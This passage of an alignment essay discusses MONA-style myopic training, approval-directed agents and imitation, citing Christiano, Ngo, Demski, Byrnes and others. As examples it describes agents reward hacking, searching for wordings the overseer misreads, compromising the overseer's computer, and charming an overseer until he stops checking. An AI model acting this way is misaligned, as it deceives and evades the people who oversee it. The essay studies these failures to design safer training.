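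The MONA experiments later supported part of Shah's case, because ordinary RL produced hacks and myopic credit didn't, even though both used the same ratings. Shah had also suggested in 2020 that an overseer could watch a whole episode before rating each action in it. Ngo replied that if several actions together fooled the overseer, they would all earn high ratings. The MONA team sided with Ngo on this point, and MONA excludes this kind of approval. None of these experiments tested what the agents had come to pursue.

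Evan Hubinger pointed out that the novel example doesn't apply to imitation. If training rewards a paragraph only for how close it is to the one the overseer would have written, nobody has to imagine the rest of the book, and propaganda isn't rewarded unless the overseer would have written it himself. Ngo added a note to his essay calling this point reasonable, but said he didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods.

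He also asked why training would produce a model that tries to act as the overseer would, rather than one that has picked up the overseer's goal and pursues it directly. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thought it misleading to call such training myopic, since a model that perfectly imitates each step of a far-sighted planner is itself far-sighted. He proposed keeping the word for training in which small errors in the feedback can't cause huge errors in the results. Independent mistakes in an imitated team's answers would be tolerable, but not a mistaken belief about human values that affected many later answers. He didn't know how to turn this into a definition. Hubinger agreed that people were using the word in conflicting ways, but still thought that a model that internally tries to imitate would be safer than one that plans to minimise its training loss over many episodes.

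### Approval of the agent's own reasoning

Christiano would prefer an agent that doesn't look for the overseer's mistakes. In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, he admits that an agent which takes the most highly rated action will seek out actions that the overseer misunderstands, or that compromise the overseer's computer as soon as the overseer looks at them. He doesn't consider this fatal, for several reasons. Rating actions leaves less room for such tricks than rating whole futures would. Other AI systems can argue against a proposal while the overseer considers it, and slightly weaker ones can check the rating process beforehand. He would also like the agent's internal decisions to be approval-directed.

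Arthur might carry out a calculation because it helps predict Hugh's ratings, in which case Arthur has a goal on the inside. *Approval directed agents* describes an alternative, in which Arthur carries out the calculation because Hugh would approve of doing so. With some invented ratings:

| Step in Arthur's reasoning | Resulting advertisement | Hugh's rating of the advertisement | Hugh's rating of the reasoning step |
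|---|---|---|---|
| Look for wordings that Hugh tends to misread | Confusing, but impressive to Hugh | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| List the questions that buyers usually ask | Clear | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If Arthur chooses its reasoning to get a high final rating, it looks for wordings that Hugh misreads. If it instead chooses each step by Hugh's opinion of that step, it lists the buyers' questions and never comes across the confusing advertisement, because it isn't searching for it. Hugh would still overrate that advertisement if he saw it. This is similar to what MONA does between steps, but applied to the thinking within a single step.

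Working out whether Hugh would approve of a calculation requires another calculation, so the process has to stop somewhere. Christiano says it stops at simple rules and routines, which run because a programmer or an earlier decision put them there. Goal-directed programs also depend on such routines. On Arbital, he writes that these routines can be weaker than the overseer, who then has less to fear from any tricks they find.

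Training data is another difficulty, because there are far more examples of cause and effect than of what a user approves of. Christiano thinks ordinary machine learning can handle this. He had recently written a program that chose between two methods at each stage of an optimisation, and he could have labelled some cases with his own choice and trained a model to predict it. But he could understand both methods, and most of what happens inside a neural network isn't a choice between options that anyone could label.

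Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about whether the idea is coherent. One is that an agent might avoid maximising because its overseer disapproves of it, but until someone specifies what the agent computes instead, that computation may turn out to be maximisation too. Christiano thinks the biggest open question is whether approval could plausibly organise an agent's internal behaviour. He also expects that a system made of approved parts could make decisions too subtle for Hugh, the overseer, to understand. He counts this as an advantage, and it would help the system outperform Hugh, but Hugh would have to trust that good steps add up to a good decision.

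### Whose judgement evaluates the plan

In 2018 Demski explained approval direction using an older problem, in which an agent that maximises its utility function's output can edit the function to output a higher number. Demski credits Daniel Dewey with the remedy, which is to score every plan with the current function. The plan to edit the function then usually scores low, because it does nothing that the current function assigns value to.

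Demski calls this the easy problem. In the hard problem, a person does the scoring and the agent can deceive or manipulate him. Christiano's approach can be read as the same remedy:

future evaluation: choose the plan that Hugh will rate highest after it has happened

present judgement: choose the plan that Hugh, as he is now, rates highest

Suppose the car program could spend a month charming Hugh until he stops checking its work. He would then rate everything 1.0, but he would rate the plan 0.1 if someone described it to him today. An honest sale gets 0.8 either way. An agent that pursues his future rating would charm him, while one that consults his present judgement would sell the car honestly. MONA comes close to the second approach, since its overseer rates each step before the results can change the overseer's mind. But Demski is describing how an agent makes decisions, and training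 can encourage a way of deciding but not guarantee it.

Steven Byrnes, who rejects amplification but keeps approval direction, took up the distinction in his 2026 essay for sceptics. He thinks people sometimes make decisions the way Demski describes. His example is Alex, who takes pride in being honest because he greatly admires someone who values honesty. Alex would love to win his hero's approval, and might be able to get it by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines how his hero would react to the plan itself, rather than how he would react once deceived, and the idea becomes unpleasant.

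Byrnes attributes the pleasant feeling to "Approval Reward", which he hypothesises is part of the brain's innate reward system. He doesn't claim that pride will always stop Alex from cheating, and Alex may do so if he has strong enough reasons. The example is evidence that approval direction is compatible with general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that approval direction would be reliable. Alex responds to what he believes his hero values, and people who are proud of their honesty can define honesty loosely.

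Byrnes leaves open two problems that Demski had raised. The first is that a real person can't inspect an AI system's plans, because there would be billions or trillions of them, expressed in terms of a world-model that nobody can read. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for the person, and Byrnes doesn't know what happens when the two disagree. The second problem is that the substitute knows only what the person knows. If a system that designs new technology considers an approach no human has heard of, the substitute has no basis for an opinion. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether his analogy helps with either problem.

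A commenter, probably Wei Dai, challenged the analogy on competence. Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, has warned for several years that AI may be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, partly because these fields lack quick, easy feedback. The comments express a similar concern. The commenter asked whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao mostly chose mathematics because others can check it. If so, people face the same limit as approval-directed machines and aren't proof that anyone has overcome it. The commenter also saw nothing that would correct an imagined hero whose approval drifted away from what is good.

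Byrnes thought that such people mainly enjoy mathematics, although recognition plays a part. He said his point was narrower, since an imagined hero can affect how honestly Alex works without knowing anything about that work. If a few people sometimes act from this kind of pride, a brain can do it, and Byrnes can study how. He had no plan for building a safe system, so the question about drift remains unanswered. The imagined overseer may be competent enough for a narrow trait like honesty, but he clearly isn't competent to judge new technology.

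### Why MONA would not learn move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players at first, but they later came to see it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get such a move from MONA.

To see why, suppose that a conventional move really wins 53% of the time and move 37 wins 56%, but that the overseer forecasts 50% and 45%. Using the update from the example with the trivial tests, and an agent that starts by trying each move half the time:

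ordinary RL: α × ¼ × (0.56 − 0.53) = +0.0075α towards move 37

MONA: α × ¼ × (0.45 − 0.50) = −0.0125α, so away from it

Under MONA, training would discourage move 37 even if the agent played it and won, because the win counts only towards the last move of the game. A better forecast might not change this. If the overseer bases his approval on how he would finish the game himself, he is right to give a low rating to a move that is good only with follow-ups he wouldn't find.

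*AI Finds A Way* describes other strategies that surprised experts. The poker program Libratus made unusually large bets, and one strategy in the board game Diplomacy was to abandon the player's home territory altogether. An overseer would probably have discouraged these too. But in all three games, the rules determine exactly who has won. When the score may be faulty, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or could be exploiting the fault, and Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can generally tell which.

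Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks AlphaGo's move 37 is a poor example of what approval training gives up. Lee Sedol thought about the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow the idea once it was played. A top player might therefore have rated it quite highly, even though he wouldn't have played it. Filan finds some of the openings that later programs introduced harder to appreciate. Even then, looking about ten moves ahead often shows why a move works, while a typical game lasts around 200 moves. An M-step version of MONA might therefore learn some of these moves without rewarding each one for the final result of the game.

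### Doing better than the overseer

People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Similarly, the code for a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. These examples are a little too favourable to MONA, because they involve checking a finished product. An overseer who rates a plan has to judge it before there is anything to try out.

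Small improvements can still add up over many steps. Suppose Hugh would get £900 for his car if he sold it on his own. The program offers several advertisements, and he correctly judges that the best one would get him £940. When buyers write in, the program suggests replies. Hugh would have sent a dull reply, but he sees that one of the suggestions would raise the likely price to £970. When the haggling starts, he recognises that one of the suggested counter-offers should bring £990. The program gets £90 more than Hugh would have, although he understood every step. But it would miss a better plan whose first step looked worse to Hugh than the alternatives.

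Lindner told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea he would never have had. He therefore expects that myopic training on his feedback could produce an agent much better at research than he is, and that feedback from stronger researchers would improve the agent further. He thinks such agents could become significantly superhuman and might be able to automate alignment research. He doesn't claim they would match the best agents that outcome-based training could produce with a well-specified reward and some luck. When Filan asked for a more concrete estimate, Lindner said it was very hard to give one.

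Ngo thinks much more would be lost. He thinks AlphaGo would have been delayed by years or decades if DeepMind had needed people to understand the advantages of each of its moves before training it to that level. Lindner and Ngo are partly talking about different tasks. A researcher can explain why a proposal is promising, while a Go player may have to see how the game turns out to judge a move. Ngo says his argument applies less to agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories.

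The MONA experiments don't show how much ability, if any, an agent loses when trained on approval, because the reward they measured was faulty. Lindner saw some signs that MONA learns from less data, since an agent that soon finds good first steps explores more from promising positions. But approval is expensive to collect. A fair test would need a task with a reliable final score, so that any loss of ability could be measured.

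Filan proposed using Go for this. A program about as good as a 5-dan amateur, a strong player but well below professional level, would supply the approval by estimating how good each position is. Researchers would train a second program myopically on those estimates and see how far it could surpass the first. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, but neither knew how much stronger the second program would become.
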